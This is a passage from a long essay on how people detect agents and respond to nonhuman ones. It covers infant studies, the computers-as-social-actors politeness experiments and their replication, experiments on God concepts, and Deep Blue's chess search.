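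Later researchers used much simpler displays. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reports that a shape tends to look alive if it starts, speeds up or turns without anything touching it, but usually not if it moves steadily or changes course only when something hits it. Even a single shape on a blank background can look alive. A short line looks more alive if it turns to point along its new path than if it changes direction without turning. In another experiment, arrows moved at random but kept pointing at a target, and viewers saw them as a pack hunting prey.

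Adults may have learned to see shapes this way from watching cartoons, but Torabian and Grossman also report that babies only a couple of days old prefer to look at shapes that appear to move by themselves.

### A brown object with a beeper in it

Infants tend to look where someone else is looking. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested whether infants would do the same for something that was not a person. The researchers made a shapeless, dog-sized object out of fake brown fur and hid a light and a beeper inside it. Sometimes they gave it eyes, a nose and ears, and sometimes only a single hole.

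Each 12-month-old sat on a caretaker's lap and faced the object for a minute. For some infants, the object's behaviour was *contingent* on theirs. It beeped when the baby made a sound and flashed when the baby moved. The researchers paired each of the remaining infants with one of these and made the object beep and flash just as much, whatever the infant did. Then the object gave a long beep, turned 45 degrees to one side and stayed there for about eight seconds. A separate group faced an adult stranger, who responded to them and then turned in the same way.

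The researchers counted how often each infant looked in the direction of the turn and subtracted the looks in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a score of zero.

| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| A person who responded | 1.62 |
| The object with a face, responding | 1.54 |
| The object without a face, responding | 1.35 |
| The object with a face, not responding | 1.18 |
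| The object without a face, not responding | −0.46 |

All the scores except the last differed reliably from zero. Infants followed the responsive object with a face about as readily as they followed the person. Fur, overall shape and movement were the same in all four versions of the object, so those features were not enough to make infants follow it, but adding either a face or responsiveness was. In a separate study, adults who watched the same object divided the versions in the same way. They said things like "it was looking around the room" about the three that infants followed, but treated the fourth as a brown thing that made a noise and turned.

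Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle whether infants think the object has a mind. The fur may also have helped, since every version had it. Each session also began with an assistant greeting the object. In the responsive conditions it beeped back, so those infants had seen it take part in a sort of conversation. Seeing that may not be enough on its own, since Beier and Carey (2013) found that when infants only watch an object respond to someone else, their reaction depends on the social context.

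Still, the result bears on the earlier possibility that the inherited category for agents relies on cues only a body can supply. Something can respond at the right moment without a face or limbs. Communicating is also nearly all a chatbot does, and Reinecke adds in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that the ability to communicate often matters more to preverbal infants than physical resemblance to a typical agent.

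### A ball that takes the long way round

Treating something as an agent also means expecting it to pursue goals. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested for this expectation with an animation. Infants repeatedly watched a small circle reach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle in its way. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

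*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the needless jump than at the straight path. Infants usually look longer at what they don't expect, so this suggests that they had understood the original jump as a way of reaching the large circle. If they had merely got used to a pattern of movement, the straight path should have surprised them, because it was new. The effect disappeared when the rectangle had stood behind the small circle from the start, so that the original jump had never cleared anything.

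Twelve-month-olds can even work out a goal that they never see achieved. In another animation that Csibra describes, a small ball slipped through a gap too narrow for the big ball following it, so the big ball went around. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. The basic expectation of efficiency has also held up in more recent work. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports that 24 infants of the same age looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour, a result about 324 times as likely if infants expect efficiency as if they don't.

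The title of the 1995 paper uses a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict what it will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Two of the researchers, Csibra and Gergely, later preferred a more modest interpretation. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they point out that we can explain why the chicken crossed the road by saying that it did so to get to the other side, or that it wanted to be there. Only the second explanation attributes a mental state to the chicken. They think infants begin with the first kind, which connects an action to its result and to the obstacles in between.

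Csibra rejects the idea that infants learn about goals by watching people and then extend what they have learned to anything that moves in a similar way. Torabian and Grossman provide some support for his view. Infants attribute a goal to a self-propelled box at three months, but the comparable evidence for human hands starts at about five months. If infants learned about goals from hands, we would expect them to attribute goals to hands first. The experiments differed in other ways, though, so the comparison isn't decisive.

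Using animations is also a worry because infants may see the shapes as pictures of agents, much as an adult sees a cartoon mouse, rather than as agents themselves. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* raises this possibility. This explanation works less well for the brown object, which was in the room with the infants.

### The price of a false alarm

Guthrie and Barrett argue that natural selection produced a mechanism that responds to so little because missing a predator harmed an ancestor far more than jumping at a bush. *Religion and Morality* connects this to *error management theory*, according to which, if one of two possible mistakes has regularly been more harmful than the other, selection favours minds that avoid it, even if they make the less harmful one more often. Barrett called the resulting mechanism a *hyperactive agency detection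 device*.

Suppose something rustles in the grass, and the probability that an agent caused it is *p*. Let C_false be the loss from responding when there is no agent, and C_miss the loss from failing to respond when there is one. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions carry no loss.

- Responding costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average.
- Ignoring the noise costs *p* × C_miss on average.

Responding is better when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss. Adding *p* × C_false to both sides gives C_false < *p* × (C_false + C_miss), so the rule is to respond whenever

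*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose running from a harmless rustle does 1 unit of harm and failing to run from a leopard does 100. An ancestor should then run whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the chance is 3 per cent, running does 0.97 units of harm on average and staying put does 3, so he should run, even though 97 of every 100 such rustles are only the wind. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, he should run only when the rustle is more likely than not to come from an agent.

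These losses are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on them. Running from every rustle leaves less time to eat. If the loss from a false alarm is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

The formula includes two costs and a probability that depends on the available cues. It has no term for what the agent is made of, which fits the earlier suggestion that the inherited category is simply *agent*.

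The formula also only sets the probability at which an ancestor should run. He can run at 3 per cent while believing, correctly, that it was probably the wind. So the difference in harm between a false alarm and a missed threat explains jumpy behaviour much better than it explains mistaken beliefs, and Guthrie and Barrett wanted to explain belief in gods.

### How jumpy are people, really?

Everyday experience seems to support the theory. In Nautilus' *Why Facebook Is the Junk Food of Socializing* (2015), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies observes that people in dark alleys mistake rubbish bags for crouching figures, but not the reverse. The reverse mistake may happen more often than it seems, though, because someone who takes a crouching figure for a rubbish bag walks on and never finds out.

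*The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* describes the evidence for Barrett's device as strong and cites Heider and Simmel's film as an example. But the film is full of cues to agency. It shows that movement can be enough for people to see an agent without a face or body. It doesn't show that people see agents on hardly any evidence. To test whether the device is oversensitive, researchers have to weaken the cues and compare how often people see an agent who isn't there with how often they miss one who is.

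*I see moving people* reports a test of this kind. It used point-light displays, in which moving dots show how a body moves without showing the body, and added visual noise to make the figures harder to detect. The noise made people more likely to miss real figures, whereas the theory predicts that people in doubt will see more figures that are not there. People with stronger supernatural beliefs did not show a greater bias towards seeing figures. In an experiment at a paranormal fair, described in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, believers showed no bias towards seeing faces in ambiguous pictures, but sceptics did show a bias, as they more often mistook a face for a house.

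Participants at the fair faced no predators. If missing an agent does no harm, the formula gives no reason to expect a bias, so these experiments may not have tested the theory properly. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (2019) addresses this objection by testing threatening situations, where the theory most clearly predicts false detections, and finds that threat did not increase them. A laboratory threat is nothing like a real predator, but if the theory applies only to real danger, it is very hard to test in experiments with consenting participants.

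A better reply is that the theory has always covered more than seeing. *Religion and Morality* describes a broader version in which people attribute unexplained events, such as a run of bad luck, to some agent. Experiments with dots and faces provide no evidence for or against that version.

Some positive evidence is less specific than it looks. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* mentions an experiment in which people who were told that pure visual noise might contain letters or faces reported seeing them more than a third of the time. Since overlooking a letter never endangered our ancestors, the result seems to have more to do with expectation than with agents. That would fit *predictive processing*, the theory that perception combines what a person expects with sensory input. *I see moving people* mentions this theory as one way of rethinking how people detect agents.

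The claim that slight evidence is enough to trigger agent detection seems to be the weak part of Guthrie and Barrett's account. The response claim doesn't depend on it, because how much evidence a mechanism needs is separate from what sorts of thing can provide that evidence. A smoke alarm that goes off only in heavy smoke can still respond to burning plastic as well as burning wood.

### Crude triggers and learned concepts

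Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make brain-like AI safe, has a hypothesis about how genes could produce social instincts. He thinks that people learn almost all of their concepts from scratch, in the cortex and related parts of the brain. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent an acquaintance called Rita, or the idea that Rita thinks you are stupid. Yet Byrnes thinks that inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make that idea hurt. Those circuits must somehow connect with concepts that did not exist when the circuits formed.

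Byrnes suggests that the genome supplies crude triggers and the rest is learned. A gosling, for example, fixes on a conspicuous object during a short period some 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and afterwards follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes. Byrnes proposes that a simple inherited image processor picks out anything roughly mother-like. Its signal trains a second, learned detector to treat whatever the gosling is looking at as "mother". When the period ends, the training stops and the detector keeps its settings. Other inherited circuits then reward the gosling for staying close to whatever sets the detector off.

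He sketches a similar account of young children's fear of strangers. The child inherits circuits that detect rough signs of an adult human, perhaps from sight, sound and smell, and produce fear by default. The child does not inherit the concepts *aunt* or *stranger*. If the learned part of the brain predicts comfort, because this adult is the child's aunt, that prediction overrides the fear.

If Byrnes is right, the primal representation space is nearly empty. Goslings inherit no representation of geese, let alone of boots. Humans would likewise inherit no representation of synthetic beings, but this wouldn't show that they can't represent them, because humans can represent their aunts without having inherited a representation of aunts.

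Byrnes presents both examples as exercises in how such circuits might work. He says that he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply and isn't confident that the fear of strangers works this way in humans. He also acknowledges that someone could answer the problem by denying that concepts are learned from scratch. Caramazza and Shelton's innate networks for animals and plants would be one alternative. Newborns' preference for self-propelled shapes fits his hypothesis fairly well, since Torabian and Grossman report that researchers attribute it to a rudimentary system below the cortex, which later experience refines. But more extensive innate knowledge could produce the same preference.

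### What is left of the response claim

In its general form, the response claim is very probably false. One-year-olds followed the "gaze" of an artificial object, a lump of fake fur with a beeper inside, about as readily as they followed a person's. A defender of the claim could reply that infants learn a great deal in a year, so the mechanism that responded may not have been inherited. The newborns' looking preferences make that less plausible, although preferring to look at a shape falls well short of treating it as an agent.

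Some synthetic beings, like the boxy machine mentioned earlier, might still prompt no response because they supply none of the cues. Infants did not follow the faceless object's turns when it hadn't responded to them, even though it contained the same beeper.

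## Politeness to computers

The desktop computers of the early 1990s had no face or fur, but they responded to what people did. Such responsiveness was enough for one-year-olds to react socially to a strange brown object. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues wanted to know whether it would also make adults polite to a computer.

### Rating the tutor

People tend to speak more kindly of a piece of work when the person who did it asks for their opinion. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), illustrate this with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people how he was doing. Most people would tell him he was doing fine. A pollster who asked the same people about him would hear more complaints. She would also hear a wider range of answers, because people's honest opinions differ more than their polite ones.

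Nass and his colleagues put a computer in the mayor's place. Each participant used a computer that showed only text and buttons and taught them 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. The computer then gave them a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying it had done a great job as a tutor. Participants then rated the session on about twenty adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "friendly". Some did this on the same computer, some on another, identical one, and some on paper.

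*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports 30 participants, divided among the three ways of answering. Reeves and Nass report 22 participants in the first experiment and treat the paper questionnaire as a second experiment. In both accounts, people who answered on the computer that had taught them gave higher ratings that varied less. Reeves and Nass add that these people were more positive on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Another 30 people showed the same pattern with computers that spoke, and speech made people no more polite than text had.

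Everyone had seen the same facts, taken the same test and read the same boast, so all the groups had the same grounds for judging the tutor. If they were only reporting their opinion, it shouldn't matter where they wrote it down, but it should matter if they were following the rule against criticising someone to their face. The boast made the polite answer obvious. The participants used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs, so they were unlikely to be confused about what a computer is. When the researchers explained the prediction afterwards, all the participants said they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer.

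However, people in the other two groups had to switch to a new machine or to paper, while people in the first group continued without interruption. The interruption alone might have weakened the effect of the boast, even if politeness played no role.

### Perhaps they were being polite to the programmer

A person wrote the tutoring program, and it is reasonable to be polite about a person's work. Reeves and Nass asked participants whether they had been thinking of the programmer, and none said yes. This is weak evidence that they weren't, because they also denied being polite, and Reeves and Nass think they were wrong about that.

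Participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both. If they had been polite to spare the programmer's feelings, they would have been equally polite on both machines, but they were not.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, directly tested the explanation that computer users are addressing the programmer. Everyone had an identical interaction, but the researchers told some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, report that the two groups behaved differently. If computer users are always addressing the programmer, telling them so should have changed nothing. But telling them may have made the programmer more vivid, so the result doesn't rule out that people usually have a programmer dimly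 in mind.

### The same past, the opposite prediction

Reeves and Nass explain the politeness by evolution. They argue that for nearly all of the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that acted socially was a person, so it made sense for the brain to accept it as one automatically, and the brain still does. They repeat a story about a US congressional hearing at which the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about television violence. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop.

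Reeves and Nass conclude that people can hardly help treating a computer as they would treat a person. The argument about synthetic beings starts from the same fact about the past, but its conclusion suggests that people won't treat computers this way.

The disagreement is over whether a social mechanism applies to something it has no category for. The argument about synthetic beings rests on the assumption that it does not. Reeves and Nass assume that the mechanism applies to anything that behaves socially, because there were no exceptions during human evolution. Their version of the rule is "When in doubt, treat it as human." This resembles the earlier point that there was no selection pressure to narrow the category *agent*, except that they think people categorize the machine as human.

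Their version of history is a little too simple. Our ancestors also dealt with wolves, which respond to what people do, and treating a wolf as a person would have been a bad mistake. Selection would therefore have favored telling people apart from other responsive creatures. But until very recently, anything that used language was a person, and the tutoring computer used language.

The two arguments also contain the same kind of mistake. Reeves and Nass argue that because evolution gave people no way of telling real social partners from artificial ones, people have no automatic way of doing it. They allow that people can think their way out of the response, as when they remind themselves during a horror film that it is only a film, but say this takes effort and is hard to keep up. However, many things that take effort at first, such as reading, become automatic with practice.

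Reeves and Nass claim that *all* people respond to media in this way, whatever their age or knowledge of technology. This claim is easy to test because it is so strong. If it is right, a few more decades of living with computers should not change how people respond.

### Habits from people and scripts for machines

Politeness is hard to explain by evolution alone, because children have to learn it and, as Reeves and Nass themselves say, its rules vary between cultures. An inherited mechanism could explain why people respond socially to a machine that uses language, but it couldn't easily explain why they do so by giving a tutor an extra point for competence.

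Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call politeness an "overlearned" behaviour: people have practised it on each other for so long that they do it without reflection. A few cues are enough to trigger the habit, and Johnson and Gardner list some that computers provide: they use words, respond to what the user did earlier, and fill roles that people used to fill, such as teacher. People then act politely without considering whether it suits a computer, which would explain why the participants denied being polite. This account also assumes less than the evolutionary one, since people might be able to distinguish a computer from a person but not be doing so at the time.

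If habit explains this politeness, experience with computers could make people *more* polite to them, because practice makes any activity less deliberate. In an earlier experiment by Johnson and Gardner, flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. They then assigned 60 students at the University of Queensland to work alone, in a team of humans, or in a team that included a computer. Experienced users with a computer teammate rated its information lower than other experienced users did, and changed their own answers to be less like the computer's. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response too, because people can be especially hard on a disappointing member of their own group. That may be right, but if liking the computer more and liking it less both count as evidence that people treat it socially, it is hard to see what would count as evidence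 against it.

A *script* is what someone knows about how a familiar kind of encounter goes, such as ordering a beer in a bar. Nass, who started the "computers are social actors" (CASA) research programme, thought that people apply their scripts for dealing with humans to computers. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) suggest that people now also have scripts for dealing with machines, and that they apply these just as unreflectively. People have had more practice with computers since the 1990s, as fewer than 40% of American households owned one in 1997, compared with more than 80% in 2016.

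The evolutionary account therefore predicts that the politeness effect will stay the same. The habit account predicts that it will stay the same or grow, at least for as long as people keep learning their manners from other people. If people acquire scripts for machines, the effect should change, and it may disappear wherever those scripts don't include politeness.

### Thirty years later

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used the original scripts and content, with 132 participants whose average age was 23. As in the original, the computer called itself "this computer" and never "I". It told every participant that they had answered eight of the twelve test questions correctly, the same eight for everyone, and it praised its own teaching as it went through them. Then 74 participants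 rated the computer on that same machine, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, original | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of ratings, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The gap in the original ratings was very large, about 1.6 standard deviations, but each group had only about ten people, and experiments that small often exaggerate the effects they find. In the replication the gap was almost zero, and the margin of error allows a politeness effect of at most about 0.3 standard deviations. People may still be very slightly polite to desktop computers, but far less polite than the original study suggested. The replication also makes the worry about interruptions less pressing, because Heyselaar's participants had to get up and go next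 door, and their ratings didn't fall.

Heyselaar raises a difficulty with her own result. People are now used to computers that share everything through the cloud, so her participants might have assumed that the first computer could access what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The table is compatible with this, because both of her groups gave ratings like those of the polite group in the original study. *Computers are social actors*, an online encyclopedia article, mentions a study by Hong and Sundar in which people using cloud services judged the company behind the system more than the machine in front of them. If participants thought of both computers as belonging to one provider, changing machines would not have made them feel free to be honest.

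However, Dutch students in 2022 may simply rate tutors more generously than Stanford students did in the early 1990s. A paper questionnaire would have helped to decide between these explanations, since people don't think of paper as connected to the cloud. Heyselaar left it out because switching from screen to paper might itself change people's ratings.

### Does the effect last only while the machine is new?

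Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is *emergent*, meaning they are not yet used to it. The original participants used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on its own performance was new to them. She notes that researchers have found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa in 2020. Others found none to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

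Unless newness is measured independently of how people respond, the idea can fit almost any result. In the examples, robots count as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021, although most people had probably had little contact with one in either year. Researchers still disagree about which technologies are new. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, and suggests that robots might no longer be an emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites Heyselaar's replication but predicts that people will treat language models socially, because these are still emerging.

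Comparing people of different ages is one way to get such a measure. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 showed no effect, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still responded to computers socially. The older group is roughly the generation that was young when Nass ran his experiments, which is some reason to think his result was real and has since faded. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity, but 50-year-olds have usually used computers for many more years than 20-year-olds. If familiarity is the reason, it must matter when people got used to computers, and perhaps what the computers were like at the time.

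Something similar may be happening with language models. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied how 1,530 American adults responded to a simulated language model. The model used either text alone or text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Across these versions, people aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphised it less than older people did. How people perceive a system is different from how polite they are to it, however. Participants in the original politeness experiment were polite to a machine they firmly believed had no feelings.

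Neither comparison can separate a person's generation from their age. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites research showing that adults take in social and emotional information differently as they get older. Today's students may be nicer to computers when they are fifty. To find out, someone would have to test the same people again in thirty years.

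### Treating computers as computers

A fading effect does little to defend the response claim, because politeness to desktop computers can only have faded if people once responded to them. If the original result was a fluke, the politeness experiment is no longer evidence against the claim, but the finding that infants followed the gaze of a furry object still is. Heyselaar also repeated only one of Nass's experiments. Gambino and colleagues describe others in which people liked a computer more when it flattered them, and rated a machine with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships than one with a male voice. Those results may or may not replicate any better.

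Social responses to other kinds of machine might also last longer. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that any one of several cues is enough to evoke evolved social responses: a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, or a human or animal shape. They consider written or spoken language a weaker cue, whose effect depends on how friendly and informal it is. The tutoring computer had no face or body and wrote rather formally, so on this view it would be among the first machines that people stopped responding to socially. One of Nass's results doesn't fit this view very well, since giving the computer a voice made people no more polite.

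The claim about learning is more vulnerable. Human genes have not changed noticeably since the early 1990s, so if people were automatically polite to computers then and aren't now, experience has changed how they apply their social habits to machines. But they may only have moved the computer from one old category to another, treating it as a tool where they once treated it a bit like a person.

Most comparisons of how people treat humans and computers give no sign that people put computers in a new category. Johnson and Gardner review experiments whose conditions differ only in whether participants think they are dealing with a person or a computer. In one, people made as many jokes to a supposed computer as to a supposed person and rated it as equally funny, but they showed more amusement and made more sociable comments when they thought it was a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found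 that people tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they took to be human. In both cases, people seem to give the computer a weaker version of the treatment they give each other.

In one experiment in the review, Jettmar and Nass studied how monitoring affects people's performance and found a difference in kind between the effects of a person and a computer. When people thought a person was monitoring them, confident people did better than they did unwatched, and people who lacked confidence did worse. When they thought a computer was monitoring them, confident people did worse and people who lacked confidence did better. Treating the computer as a person would have produced the first pattern, and treating it as an ordinary tool should have produced neither. Johnson and Gardner regard this as important but initial evidence that needs confirming.

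More recent work on voice assistants also suggests that people have particular expectations of machines. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness*, a 2025 study found that people's perception of politeness depends partly on whether they believe they are communicating with a person or an artificial agent. Gambino and colleagues' scripts would explain this difference, but people could also be adjusting what they expect of a person.

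## God and Deep Blue: reasoning about minds unlike ours

People were describing minds very different from their own long before they had computers. According to Jewish, Christian and Muslim theology, God knows everything and has no body or spatial limits. Whether or not such a being exists, human ancestors did not encounter it as they encountered predators, so natural selection is unlikely to have given people a category for it. If people can still reason about God as theology describes him, they may be able to reason about synthetic beings too.

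### The boy in the river

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, tested whether people use the idea of God they profess. They played university students eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy swimming alone gets his leg stuck between two rocks and prays. At the time, God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free.

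After each story the students answered a few other questions, such as whether the author was over 30, so that they would remember the gist and not the exact words. They then heard statements and had about two seconds after each to mark whether it had been in the story. Of the 66 statements, 44 concerned ordinary facts, such as whether the boy was alone. The other 22 described God in human terms that the story had not used. One was that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. Someone who thinks of God as answering any number of prayers at once has no reason to falsely remember that detail.

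The students also completed a questionnaire about God. Many were atheists or agnostics, so Barrett and Keil asked everyone to assume that God exists and to answer from their own idea of him. About 94% agreed that God knows everything, and the same share agreed that he can do several mental activities at once. Nobody thought he is in only one place at a time. In the memory test, the students were right about 86.2% of the ordinary facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they weren't just unsure but tended to remember a more human God than the one in the story.

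Every statement about God was false, so a student who said yes when in doubt would seem to imagine a very human God. To avoid this problem, Barrett and Keil asked 13 new students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words, with no statements to accept or reject. Half of the 52 versions added a detail that made God more human. Several students, for example, wrote that a jet was so loud that God could no longer hear two birds singing. Only two versions added one that made God less human.

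Barrett and Keil also ran the memory test with a synthetic being. They told 15 students about Uncomp, a supercomputer that the United Nations would build to keep the peace in the year 4093. Uncomp consisted of tiny discs covering every square centimetre of the Earth. It had no central processor, could read minds, and could do many things in many places at once. Only one student made any mistakes on a short quiz about this description. The students then heard the same stories with Uncomp in God's place.

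The students who heard about Uncomp were right about 81.5% of the ordinary facts and 49.1% of the statements that made Uncomp too human. Some remembered it moving from place to place, although they had all just learned that it couldn't. They did better than the students who heard about God, but much worse than they should have if they were applying the description. Barrett and Keil think the most likely explanation is that the description was too new and complicated to use, and a human model was easier.

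### Was it the wording?

In the story about the boy, *though* God was answering a prayer far away, he responded *before long*. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, points out that "though" makes sense here only if being busy elsewhere might have delayed God. On this view, students who remembered God finishing one prayer first had correctly understood what the wording implied. The stories also describe God as listening, watching and enjoying a smell, which suggests a being with senses like ours.

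The scoring was also rather strict. In another story, a woman lost in a cave prays aloud and God responds by moving a stone. Students who then accepted the statement that God *heard* her prayer and helped her were marked wrong, because hearing is a human way of finding things out. But many people who believe that God has no ears would still say that he hears prayers.

To address the worry about wording, Barrett and Keil gave printed stories to 81 more students. The students could reread the stories and take as long as they liked. The main character varied between groups. One group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings from another dimension with powers much like God's, and had descriptions of those powers beside them as they read. Another group rated how far God had the same powers, then read about God.

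The scores below are each group's accuracy on the statements about the main character, as a percentage of its accuracy on ordinary facts. The students who had listened to the original recordings scored 45%.

| Main character | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46% |
| God, after an instruction to think of him as radically unlike a human | 56% |
| God | 62% |
| God, after rating his powers | 77% |
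| Mog, Beebo and Swek | 93% |

If the wording forced readers to imagine someone human, it should have done so for Mog too. But Westh replies that the descriptions of Mog and the others strongly prompted readers to imagine someone nonhuman, and that rating God's powers did so more weakly. Both explanations fit the results in the table. Westh proposes rewriting the stories without phrases like "though" and "before long" to see whether the errors go away.

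The table counts against one popular interpretation, that people fall back on a humanlike God because they have to think quickly. Students with the text in front of them and no time limit still made many of the same errors. The instruction to think of God as radically unlike a human didn't help either. Westh suggests that stories themselves call for humanlike characters. He gives the example of EnkAi, the god of the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania, who lives among people in myths but is the sky or the earth in hymns.

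A later experiment, reported in *The Embodied God* (Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues, 2019), used no stories. The researchers asked 127 Christians to judge statements as true or false according to their theology, as quickly and accurately as they could. Theology and ordinary intuitions about people gave the same answer for some statements but not for others. For instance, the statement that God is at my church when he is not at other churches is false in their theology, though it would be true if God were a person. Participants were slower and less accurate when theology and intuition conflicted.

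The researchers then replaced "God" with "my priest" in most of the statements and asked another group to judge them. This group did no worse on the statements that had caused trouble before, so clumsy wording can't explain the result. The experiment is much better evidence than the stories that a human model interferes with how people think about God, but it also suggests that the interference is fairly mild. In a small repeat, 19 Christian students correctly judged about 90% of the conflicting statements on God's location and physical nature, compared with 95% of the others. For statements about his mind, the figures were 88% and 96%.

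Research on children suggests the same. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) review evidence that adults clearly distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less so in their indirect responses. Children's answers often resemble the adults' indirect responses. Barlev and colleagues mention one study in which children under five who thought their mother's knowledge was limited thought the same of God's. If these findings hold, adults may learn to correct the human model rather than outgrow it.

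### Ghosts that are mostly people

Barrett and Keil summarise the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's theory of why religious ideas take the form they do. In this theory, a successful idea breaches a few of the expectations that come with an inherited category and keeps the rest. Among the Fang of Cameroon, whom Boyer studied, the ghosts of ancestors belong to the same category as living people. A ghost might lack a body but still want things, notice things and take offence, so anyone who hears about one can work out how to stay on good terms with it. People would struggle to reason with an idea that breached too many expectations, and would find one that breached none too dull to pass on.

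In Boyer's theory, people start by putting a being into a category. Barrett and Keil saw that this is difficult to apply to the God of the theologians, who isn't supposed to belong to any category that includes humans. They suggest that the theory describes the concept of God people use when following a story. Because God has a mind and wants things, people place him in the nearest category they have, beings with minds, whose most familiar members are human.

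Boyer thinks a mind is the only human feature people always give their gods, and that a human body or face is optional. People's stated beliefs fit this view. In *Attributes of God* (2016), participants decided which human properties God could have, and chose psychological ones more often than bodily ones. But Barlev and colleagues found that intuitions about bodies also slowed people down, in their first experiment by more than twice as much as intuitions about minds. People may deny that God has a body and still have to set aside the thought of one.

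This is useful for thinking about synthetic beings because it lets people represent something new without a new inherited category. They can start with *person* and make corrections. This works well when only a few corrections are needed. But the more a mind differs from a human one, the more corrections it needs (Uncomp needed about half a dozen), and the easier it is to forget one.

### Kasparov and the pawn

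In 1989 a French magazine asked Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold his title. Computers had already beaten two top grandmasters. Kasparov answered, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (translated by Winter in *Chess and Computers*). He said that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He thought it equally absurd that a machine might write a novel or conduct the interview.

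In February 1996 Kasparov began a match against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. During the first game the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". The sacrifice broke up his pawns and opened the board when his king was already somewhat exposed. He might have played the move himself, trusting his instinct that he would eventually win the pawn back, but it stunned him from Deep Blue because he believed computers couldn't judge such long-term consequences. He lost the game.

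Kasparov later found out how Deep Blue had done it. A chess program of this kind works by *search*. It generates the legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, and continues as deep as time allows. It then scores each final position, based largely on which pieces each side has left. Finally, it works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

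Suppose a pawn is worth 1 point and the program can either make a quiet move or give up a pawn. If it searches two moves ahead, giving up the pawn scores −1 and the quiet move scores 0, so it makes the quiet move. If it searches far enough to reach a position where it has won the pawn back and the opponent's defences are weaker, giving up the pawn might score +0.5, so it gives up the pawn. Its choice changes because it searches further, using the same simple scoring and without acquiring any intuition about scattered pawns.

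According to Kasparov, Deep Blue calculated far enough ahead to see that it would recover the pawn six moves later. His statement that it considered every possible move can't be literally true. With about 30 legal moves in each position, six moves by each player give 30¹², or roughly 530 quadrillion, lines of play. Checking them all at 100 million positions a second would take around 170 years. Chess programs save time by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. For example, once a program finds one reply that would let the opponent win its queen, it doesn't need to examine the other 29 replies to know that the move is bad. In the best case, this cuts the search to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion, positions, which takes 15 seconds.

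The same method also produced moves that looked nothing like a human's. The Washington Examiner reports that late in that game, Kasparov was attacking Deep Blue's king when the computer used two moves to capture a stray pawn. Experts were aghast, because no human would have dared. A program doesn't need nerve to ignore such an attack if it has calculated that the attack fails.

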